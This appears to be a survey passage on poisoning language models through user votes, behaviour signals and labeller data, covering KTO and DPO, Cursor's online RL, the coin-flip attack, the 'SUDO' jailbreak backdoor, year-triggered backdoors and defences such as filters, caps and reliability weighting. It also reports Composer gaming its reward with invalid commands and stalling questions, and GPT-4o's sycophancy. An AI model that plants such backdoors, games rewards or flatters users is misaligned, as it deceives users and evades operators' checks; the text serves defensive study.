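Less demanding defences leave more gaps. Removing duplicates would catch an adversary who plants eight identical images, but even one copy helps the adversary, and the attack on images still worked when the adversary had only a similar picture. Removing exact duplicates would also miss the planted sentences about Alice, because each contains a different number.

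Filters that look for suspicious examples also work poorly. Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. The best setting caught 39% of the planted examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were legitimate.

An output filter can stop a model from repeating its training data word for word, but many leaks take another form. In one of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, the adversary recovered 5.5% of the questions almost word for word and 9.6% when reworded versions counted. Membership inference does not require the model to repeat anything, since the adversary already has the record and needs only the model's confidence. Hiding the confidence scores would make membership inference harder, but the attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier and the shared spam filter use only the label that the system returns to every user.

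## Assistants trained on user ratings and behaviour

People who use a chatbot or a coding assistant often help to train its next version. Some rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Others accept a suggestion, delete it or complain about it, and the operator records what they did. These users judge text that the model has written, so an adversary among them cannot simply submit a false statement as the right answer. But the adversary chooses the prompt, and can use it to make the model write almost anything and then rate the result.

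### How a vote changes a model

A language model gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability. Preference tuning raises the probability of replies people liked and lowers the probability of replies they disliked.

*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, needs only single replies and a vote on each. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, set out its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. It is the average over all votes of:

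1 − σ(*f* × β × [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*)])

where *r*(*x*, *y*) = log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The reply has probability π under the new model and π₀ under the old one, so *r* is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The term *z*₀ measures how far the new model has moved from the old one on that prompt, averaged over all its replies. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the balance between fitting the votes and staying close to the old model. Training makes a downvoted reply less likely and an upvoted reply more likely, with the upvoted reply's increase exceeding the general shift in the model's replies to that prompt.

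Suppose β is 0.1 and *z*₀ is 0. Before training, the two models are identical, so *r* is 0 and the loss on every vote is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted reply, *r* rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.483. Doubling the probability of a downvoted reply would raise the loss to 0.517.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), published by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, learns from pairs. It suits a service that shows two replies side by side and asks which is better. If *y*⁺ is the reply the user chose and *y*⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is the average of:

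−log σ(β × [*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)])

Training therefore raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. With β at 0.1, if the chosen reply's probability doubles and the rejected reply's halves, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

Operators can also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate a reply. They then adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give to its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which loved messages made up 10%.

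This rebalancing increases an adversary's influence. At the natural rate, 100,000 Love reactions would come from about 100 million messages. Someone who added 1,000 more would supply about 1% of the examples with Love reactions but only 0.001% of the messages. When most users never vote, an adversary's share of the votes can be far larger than their share of the traffic.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

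Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do instead of asking them to vote. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, its expected reward is:

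0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This reward favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends, for example, on a suggestion's length. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete larger tasks. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round has five steps:

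1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's parameters.
4. Run the new version on a collection of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and look for significant regressions.
5. Release the new version if the results are good.

The whole round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the method works best when the data comes from the model being trained. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

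Training on live behaviour has twice taught Composer to exploit a gap in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

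These faults arose without an adversary, and one of them changed a figure that Cursor was already watching. A deliberate attack could be much narrower. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in the roughly two hours that one training round takes. An adversary whose accounts made 3,000 of those requests would control only 0.009% of them. But if they all concerned a little-used payment library, they might outnumber the honest requests about that library ten to one, and a general coding benchmark would probably not test that library. The short cycle would also let the adversary see the same day whether the attack was working, although Cursor could repair the model just as quickly.

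### When honest ratings make a model worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

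Several checks missed the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use measures like thumbs-up rates and side-by-side choices, so a model that has learned to please people tends to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

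By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

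The rollback does not show how much of the damage came from the votes, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The experiment at Meta isolates the effect of ratings better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. The version with the highest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the one with none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

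That version also said goodbye too often. People tend to give a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. In a version that gave Love reactions a third of the weight, they rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by only 4%, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. The problem arose even though users rated sincerely, because their ratings reflected a pleasant moment rather than a good answer.

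### Poisoning through prompts alone

An adversary can influence this kind of training without rating any answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that collects its users' prompts, has the model answer them during reinforcement learning, and scores the answers with a reward model. The adversary in this study wants the model to produce abusive text whenever a prompt mentions a chosen name.

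The attack exploits mistakes in the reward model. The adversary looks for toxic sentences that a reward model similar to the operator's scores highly. They put one of these sentences in a prompt with the chosen name and a short string of characters that makes a model likely to repeat the sentence. If the operator's model repeats it and the operator's reward model also scores it highly, training reinforces toxic text in connection with that name.

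Adversaries need few prompts when the training set is small. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI used an average of about 38 prompts per user. At that rate, one to five people could supply 1% of a set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues put the number of people at two to ten.

The table shows the results of their stronger method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A classifier scored each reply for toxicity, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

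| Poisoned share of prompts | Score without the name | Score with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 |

The largest effect came from the smallest amount of poison. More poison should do more damage, so this suggests that chance differences between training runs account for much of the variation. In one test on a smaller model, randomly chosen prompts containing the name led to a higher score (0.256) than either kind of crafted prompt (0.199 and 0.235). The paper's conclusion that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" goes well beyond these results.

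The reward models were also simple classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better reward model would weaken the attack and that commercial assistants may refuse many of the prompts.

### The coin-flip attack

In a study by Hilel and colleagues from MIT and IBM, the adversary can write prompts and vote on the model's responses. For example, the adversary might want a model to state that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. They tell the model to flip a coin and write that Wag is a jungle animal if it lands heads, or that Wag is a dog-walking app if it lands tails. The prompt ends with the ordinary question "What is Wag?" The adversary then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the other one.

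The coin flip matters because if the adversary simply told the model to repeat the false sentence, the sentence's probability would already be close to 100%, and an upvote could hardly raise it. If the model almost never wrote the sentence, the adversary would have few chances to reward it.

A short calculation shows why one half is best. Let *p* be the probability of the false sentence in a choice between two. At the start of training, an upvote on the false sentence pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, and the adversary gets to cast that vote in a share *p* of attempts. A downvote on the honest sentence pushes in the same direction with strength *p*, in a share 1 − *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to:

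*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest when *p* is one half. At 1% or 99%, the push is about 25 times weaker.

The adversary wants the false sentence to appear when other people ask about wags without mentioning a coin. The long prompt ends with the ordinary question, so training that makes the sentence more likely after the long prompt also tends to make it more likely after the question alone.

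The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For the invented animals, they trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then paired a false answer with an honest one for questions about each topic and counted how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability.

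| What the adversary planted | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | False answers without poison | False answers with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, coin flip only | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, coin flip and question | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animals, adversary also writes the replies | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| Fake financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |
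| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The fake news consisted of four headlines, including one reporting a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. The researchers trained 60 models on each headline for every combination of poisoned and clean data. In the coding test, the adversary rewarded programs that connect to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking its security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper impersonate the exchange.

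The models still scored around 60% on a short test of general knowledge, so an operator who relied on that kind of test would have released them.

The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the data, as it does in some attacks on scraped text. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 clean ones, the fake-news attack succeeded 85% of the time, and adding thousands more clean examples did not stop it. The paper's versions differ on how many poisoned examples the 73% result required. The later version gives 100, or about 1% of the data, while the wording of an earlier one implies 1,000, or about 9%. This difference greatly affects estimates of how many accounts an attack would need.

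### How far the results go

The multiple-choice test makes the attack look more powerful than it would be in a conversation. Each question already contains the false sentence, so the model only has to prefer it. When Hilel and colleagues asked open questions such as "What is Wag?", the invented facts hardly ever appeared in the answers.

Insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of open answers, probably because the model could already write code that switches off the certificate check, and the votes only had to make it do so more often. To state an invented fact, the model has to combine words it would otherwise almost never put together. The coding result is also easier to trust, because the researchers could check directly whether a program contained the flaw, whereas they relied on another language model to judge the other answers.

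The paper says that a few hundred poisoned votes are enough to change a model's behaviour, but the multiple-choice coding test used 2,000, or 40% of the data. For the open questions, the researchers trained the models with smaller steps and three passes over the data instead of one, to keep KTO from making the models collapse. It is therefore uncertain whether the settings behind the multiple-choice results would produce an assistant fit for release.

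DPO gave far weaker results than KTO, with effects of only 11% and 5%. *LLM Hypnosis* nevertheless calls the two methods comparable, and its abstract concludes that the vulnerability is "not loss-specific". The DPO figures support a more modest conclusion, that the attack may work to some extent with other methods. An operator's choice of training method could greatly affect its exposure.

The clean data also did little to counteract the adversary's feedback. Zephyr had already been trained on the same public collection, and its examples had nothing to do with the adversary's topics. On a real service, many people ask about the Federal Reserve, and some would downvote a reply announcing an emergency rate rise that never happened. No other ratings would offset the adversary's on an invented animal, because nobody else asks about it.

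The experiments covered one model, two invented animals, four headlines and one coding flaw, and did not test a commercial training system. The authors say that companies may already have filters that stop the attack. They contacted major providers, but how those providers select the votes they train on is not public. The experiments do show that votes can change more than a model's tone. They are stronger evidence that an attacker could alter choices the model already makes, such as how it writes a network request, than that an attacker could plant new facts.

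### Discarding votes on dictated replies

The most direct defence is to ignore a vote if the prompt told the model what to write. In the invented-animals attack, the upvoted sentence appears word for word in the prompt, so a simple text comparison would find it. An adversary could avoid an exact match by supplying the sentence in another language and asking for a translation, or by splitting it across several messages.

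A stronger filter would compare how likely the model is to produce a sentence with and without the user's added instructions. Suppose the false sentence has a 50% chance of being produced after the coin-flip prompt but a one-in-a-billion chance after "What is Wag?" alone. The added instructions have made it 500 million times more likely, which is good evidence that the user supplied the content. For this check, the operator needs a reliable way to separate the question from the instructions around it.

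Both filters would also discard honest votes. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for corrections gets back mostly their own words, and someone who asks about a document gets an answer that depends on it. These are some of the most common uses of an assistant. The operator could keep such votes to judge editing or summarising, but not to train the model to answer questions without the supplied text.

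The coding attack is harder to filter. The prompt names one setting and leaves the model to write the program, and honest programmers often name settings too. An operator could instead scan upvoted programs and exclude those with known security flaws. This would catch the disabled certificate check but miss any flaw the scanner does not recognise.

Meta's experience suggests caution about filters in general. Users rarely give a Love reaction when the chatbot refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse, so a model trained on these reactions learns to refuse less. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. That reward penalises dangerous replies, but probably not a polite false statement about the Federal Reserve. Chen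 and colleagues suggest having several reward models check high-scoring replies for toxicity, which has the same weakness.

Operators can also use training methods that tolerate some dishonest votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), for example, describes one that removes the comparisons that most influence the model.

### Caps and agreement between users

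Contribution caps do less harm here than they do for spam reports, because most people seldom vote. At Meta's rate of one Love reaction per thousand messages, someone who sends 20 messages a day would give one about every 50 days. A cap of two votes a month would therefore not affect the typical user, but an adversary who wanted to cast 200 votes in a month would need 100 accounts. The cap would also discard votes from frequent voters, who may be the people most willing to rate difficult answers carefully.

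Under a cap, 100 fake accounts still count as 100 people, so the operator may also want evidence that users agree. It could refuse to train on a new factual claim until, say, five unrelated people had upvoted replies containing it. A person with one account could then not plant the jungle animal, however often they voted. If they had several accounts, they would need to make the accounts look unrelated, which is harder when all of them ask about the same obscure word in the same week.

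This rule suits popular topics, where the operator has many votes to compare. On rare topics, it would discard nearly every vote, including that of the only specialist who noticed a mistake about an uncommon disease. An operator could relax the rule for downvotes, since a downvote does not put a new claim into the model. But adversaries can misuse that exception, as they do in the coin-flip attack when they downvote the honest sentence.

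Neither capping each user's influence nor requiring agreement among users would have prevented ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the votes came from a very large number of unrelated people, many of whom preferred the more agreeable replies. Requiring agreement could make the problem worse, since flattery pleases people whatever the subject, while a correction is useful only to the person who made the mistake.

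### Waiting before release

An operator can hold back votes for a week or two before training on them. The delay gives it time to find hijacked accounts and groups of accounts that vote together, and to delete their votes before they affect a model. The operator can also test the finished model before releasing it.

Longer tests help only if they measure the right thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trains conversational characters for its social apps, reports week-long trials that typically gave the new and old models 10% of traffic each. The developers considered models that predict thumbs-up votes unsuitable for direct training and used them only as an extra score when ranking replies. Even so, usage fell by 2.9% in the live trial of the twelfth version. A reward model preferred that version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users,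 but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from staff.

The developers now treat a large gap between those two figures as a warning, and they try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. This is an easy way to notice that training has fitted the ratings too closely, but it would not reveal a false headline or a flaw in one kind of program.

A trusted test set can cover some of these narrower cases. For example, an operator could ask each new model to write a few hundred programs that connect to banks and exchanges, then scan them for disabled security checks. A model that disabled the checks in 60% of its programs would fail. The operator cannot list every false claim an adversary might plant, but as with spam filters, it can compare the old and new models and trace the largest changes back to the votes that caused them.

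Quarantining votes before training on them conflicts with Cursor's method, which depends on data from the current model. After a week, the votes would apply to a version that the company had replaced dozens of times. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old data is harder and more likely to reinforce a behaviour too much. A company that needs current data could keep the fast cycle for most code and apply slower, stricter rules to sensitive code, such as programs that handle passwords or payments.

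## Volunteers and paid workers who write and label examples

Operators also recruit volunteers, who submit questions to public collections along with the answers a model should learn, and paid workers, who write prompts and mark the better of two replies. Someone who writes the answers can put any text directly into the training set, whereas a user who can only write prompts and vote must first get the model to produce that text. But an operator has more control over a workforce than over its users, because it can decide who joins, who sees each example and how many people judge it.

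### Submitted examples that affect other tasks

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model on many different tasks, each stated as an instruction, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. Some of the public collections used for this, such as Super-NaturalInstructions, invite contributions from anyone. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studies what an adversary could achieve by contributing about 100 examples.

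In their main experiment, the adversary wanted models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The researchers took hostile texts that mentioned him, labelled them positive and spread 100 of them over five of the ten training datasets. These made up about 2% of the roughly 5,000 examples. They then tested the models on 13 datasets not used in training, covering subjects such as product reviews and hate speech. A model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of negative texts as positive when they mentioned James Bond, and its accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

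The attack also worked with correct labels, so checking every label would not have exposed it. The adversary chose positive texts that a similar model classified as negative, such as a review that calls the characters bland and then praises Bond. With 100 of these, the model misclassified 55.6% of the negative texts, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%.

A second attack aimed to make models fail at any task involving the chosen phrase. The planted examples covered many kinds of task, and the answer to each was just the phrase. On new tasks, the poisoned models mostly produced fragments averaging two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. The variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost when the phrase was inserted. Spreading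 the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. An operator that caps contributions should therefore count each person's examples across all tasks, since a cap per task would only encourage an adversary to spread examples over more tasks.

Wan and colleagues tried two defences against the James Bond attack. The first was to train a model briefly and remove the examples it fitted worst. Removing half the poison this way meant discarding 6.3% of the data. After retraining, the model still misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts and was three percentage points less accurate on ordinary ones. The initial training had to be brief because after six passes over the data the model had already learned the poison, and removing half of it then meant discarding 53.2% of the data. The second defence, stopping training after two passes instead of ten, reduced the misclassification rate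 to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

The figure of 100 examples comes from a small training set, so 100 may not be enough in a collection of a million.

### Dishonest rankings

Workers who rank answers usually cannot change the text, but they can lie about which answer is better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested an attack called RankPoison, which makes a model write longer answers. Customers often pay by the token, so longer answers cost them more. The attack chooses which labels to flip in three steps:

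1. Find comparisons in which the worker preferred the shorter answer.
2. Keep those in which a reward model gives the two answers similar scores. Flipping these does little damage to the model's safety.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length.

The researchers applied this to a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result.

| Labels flipped | Average length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
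|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, random choice from step 1 | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |

RankPoison affected length more than random flipping did, and damaged safety less. But to pick the most effective 5% of labels to flip, the adversary must search the whole dataset. A worker who judged 5% of the comparisons could flip only those. The results apply better to a company that sells labelled data, or to someone who can edit the finished file.

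In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a worker who writes the prompts and ranks the replies. This worker asks for something harmful, adds the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful reply as better. The worker aims to create a backdoor that lets anyone get around the model's safety training by adding the word to a request.

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the training data, was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Without poisoning, the model scored the safer reply higher 73% of the time. With poisoning, it did so only 42.5% of the time when the prompt contained "SUDO". Its accuracy on prompts without the word did not fall.

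The chat model was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own replies, so the adversary no longer chooses the text. If the chat model rarely writes a harmful reply to a "SUDO" prompt, the corrupted reward model has few such replies to reward. Poisoning 3% was enough with two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one, or with a backdoor limited to the subject of murder.

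Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical, but this depends on the size of the workforce. If 100 people do equal amounts of work, five of them supply 5% of the data. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. Screening the prompts would not help much, because companies collect this kind of data by asking workers to write harmful requests.

### Model size, triggers and poison share

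Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the James Bond attack but less vulnerable to the attack on all tasks. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models and also found no consistent effect of size. In one test, the adversary rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and added "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. The table shows how much more often models mentioned the planted subject when the trigger was present, averaged over the four subjects.

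| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 |

A model with a low figure may still be unsafe, because the choice of trigger can matter more than the choice of model. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only 6 points more often when the trigger was "What do you think?", but 97 points more often when it was "SUDO". Triggers that looked out of place tended to work better, although a person reading the data would also notice them more easily.

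Searching the training data for suspicious phrases can miss related triggers that never appear in it. Fu and colleagues trained models to be less helpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, but not when it gave 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness with the earlier years and 27 with the later ones. It scored 32 when the prompt gave the year as 2027, which appeared nowhere in the training data.

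The effect of the attack grew with the share of poison. For mentions of Trump by Qwen-1.5-14b, the researchers fitted this equation, in which *f* is the frequency of mentions and *r* the poisoned share:

log *f* = 182.42*r* − 5.82

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but according to the equation, small amounts have little effect and larger ones a dramatic effect. The equation gives a frequency of 0.3% with no poison, 0.36% when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 1.8% at 1% and 71% at 3%. It must also stop holding before 5% of the data is poisoned, where it gives a frequency far above 100%.

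More recently, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to teach two models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The effects were weaker than such a large share might suggest. The attack worked more often than before on new prompts for both models, but what they had learned from the comparisons carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. Hilel and colleagues found a similar gap between multiple-choice and open questions when they planted facts through votes.

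### Test questions and repeated labels

An operator can check workers by giving them questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose a worker compares pairs of replies, and 20 of the pairs are hidden test questions. Someone who guesses has about a one in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. But a saboteur who lies only about one company will pass, unless a test question is about that company. Test questions also stop working if workers recognise them and share the answers.

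Another check is to have several people label the same example. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used both checks in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge messages sent to a chatbot. Each assignment included one conversation with a known answer, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Three people judged each message, and the researchers used the majority's judgment.

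Repeated labelling works much better when examples are assigned at random. If colluding workers cannot choose what they label, they can outvote honest workers only when enough of them happen to receive the same example. The table assumes that honest workers are always right and that each label comes from a different, randomly chosen worker in a large pool.

| Workers who collude | False labels with one worker each | With a majority of three | With a majority of five |
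|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

The protection works best when colluders are rare, and it multiplies the cost of labelling by three or five. Fake accounts weaken the protection, as they weaken contribution caps.

As a cheaper precaution, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the replies. An adversary would then need a colluder in both roles. If 5% of workers colluded, they would write 5% of the prompts but rank the replies to only 5% of those, poisoning 0.25% of all comparisons. Poisoning 5% would take about 22% of the workers. Honest workers would also correctly rank the replies to many of the "SUDO" prompts, which would weaken the backdoor further.

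### Estimating each worker's reliability

A plain majority vote counts careless workers as much as careful ones. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any of the right answers. For questions with two possible answers, a simplified version works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
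2. Estimate each worker's accuracy *p* from how often they agree with those answers.
3. Vote again, giving each worker a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full method assigns a probability to each answer instead of choosing one, and estimates how often each worker makes each kind of mistake.

Suppose five people label the same large set of comparisons. Three are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other two guess independently of each other. A plain majority vote is right about 92% of the time. The careful workers each agree with that vote 89% of the time, which gives each a weight of 2.1. The guessers each agree with it 57% of the time and get a weight of 0.3. When two careful workers disagree with the other three, they lose the plain vote but win the weighted vote by 4.2 to 2.7. Weighting raises accuracy to about 97%, and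 the low weights show the operator which two workers to investigate.

Now suppose that three of the five collude and always give the same wrong answer. They win every vote, so the method estimates that they are always right. The two honest workers agree with the majority only 10% of the time, which gives each a weight of −2.2. Because this weight is negative, the method counts an honest worker's vote for the right answer as evidence against that answer. The operator ends up more confident in the false labels than it would have been after a plain vote.

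Test questions would easily expose these three, because they would get every one wrong. Colluders who answer honestly except on one subject are harder to catch. If that subject makes up 1% of the comparisons, their estimated reliability stays high, and they still win three votes to two whenever it comes up.

Like a rule that requires users to agree, this method also gives less weight to honest people with unusual tastes or knowledge.

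### Helpers and trolls

Ju and colleagues at Meta applied a related idea to chatbot users who label messages as safe or unsafe. Usually only one person labels each message, so there are no other votes to compare. The researchers therefore split the data into parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and used it to predict the labels in that part. They treated a user's label as suspect if the prediction differed from it.

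They compared several ways of using these predictions. One removed each suspect message. Another removed all of a user's messages if too many were suspect. A third removed the worst users and then the suspect messages of everyone else. A fourth, called Soft PURR, scored each message as follows:

score = α × *f* + (1 − α) × *g*

Here *f* is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose, *g* is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

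In the main tests, half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were simulated trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls wrote only messages that were unsafe but hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them all safe. The table shows the error rate of the final classifier.

| Method | Helpers only | With ordinary trolls | With gaslight trolls |
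|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, judging people as well as messages reduced the error from 19% to 12%. Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, partly because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. Against gaslight trolls, all of these methods made the classifier worse than no defence. The researchers suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind.

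These experiments were small, with about 200 training messages and ten per user. The researchers also tested Soft PURR on 527 messages from real users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, where it identified poor-quality messages more accurately than a method that judged each message alone. They did not test whether this produced a better chatbot.

### How many labels must an adversary change?

If false labels get past these checks, the damage depends on how the model learns from them. Two theoretical studies consider an adversary who wants DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, to produce a particular model. Both simplify the language model to one that scores each answer by multiplying fixed numerical features by learned weights and adding the results.

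Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an adversary who can add comparisons but not alter existing ones. They assume the adversary knows everything about the training and can write answers with any combination of features. They calculate a number of added comparisons that is enough for the attack to succeed. This number grows in proportion to the amount of honest data.

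That does not prove that the adversary needs so many. The study also gives a minimum for DPO. Ignoring the adversary's tolerance for small errors, it is roughly:

λ*D*²/0.28 − *N*

Here *D* is the distance between the weights of the starting model and those of the adversary's target, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *N* is the number of honest comparisons. If λ is 1 and *D* is 10, the adversary must add about 260 comparisons to an honest set of 100. For an honest set of 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum on how many comparisons the adversary must add.

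Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, assume the adversary can flip existing labels but not add any. Their attack relies on the fact that, for DPO in this setting, flipping a label changes its push on the weights by the same amount throughout training. Let *v* be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, *s* the probability that DPO currently gives to the original choice, and β the constant from the DPO loss. The original label pushes the weights by β(1 − *s*)*v*, and the flipped label pushes them by −β*sv*. The difference is always β*v* because the terms containing *s* cancel.

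An adversary can therefore work out the effect of every possible flip before training starts. The adversary must then find a set of flips whose combined effect cancels the push of the honest data at the target model. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, so one version of the attack picks flips one at a time, each time choosing the one that best cancels what remains of the push. Because no *v* is longer than 2, the attack needs at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) flips, where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the original push. If ‖*g*‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the attack needs at least 200 flips.

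The two results seem to conflict, since one suggests that an attack may take a great deal of data and the other calls its attack efficient. They differ mainly in what the adversary may do:

| | Nika and colleagues | Yang, Xu and Lai |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add comparisons | Flip existing labels |
| Available text | Any pair of answers the adversary needs | Only pairs already in the dataset |
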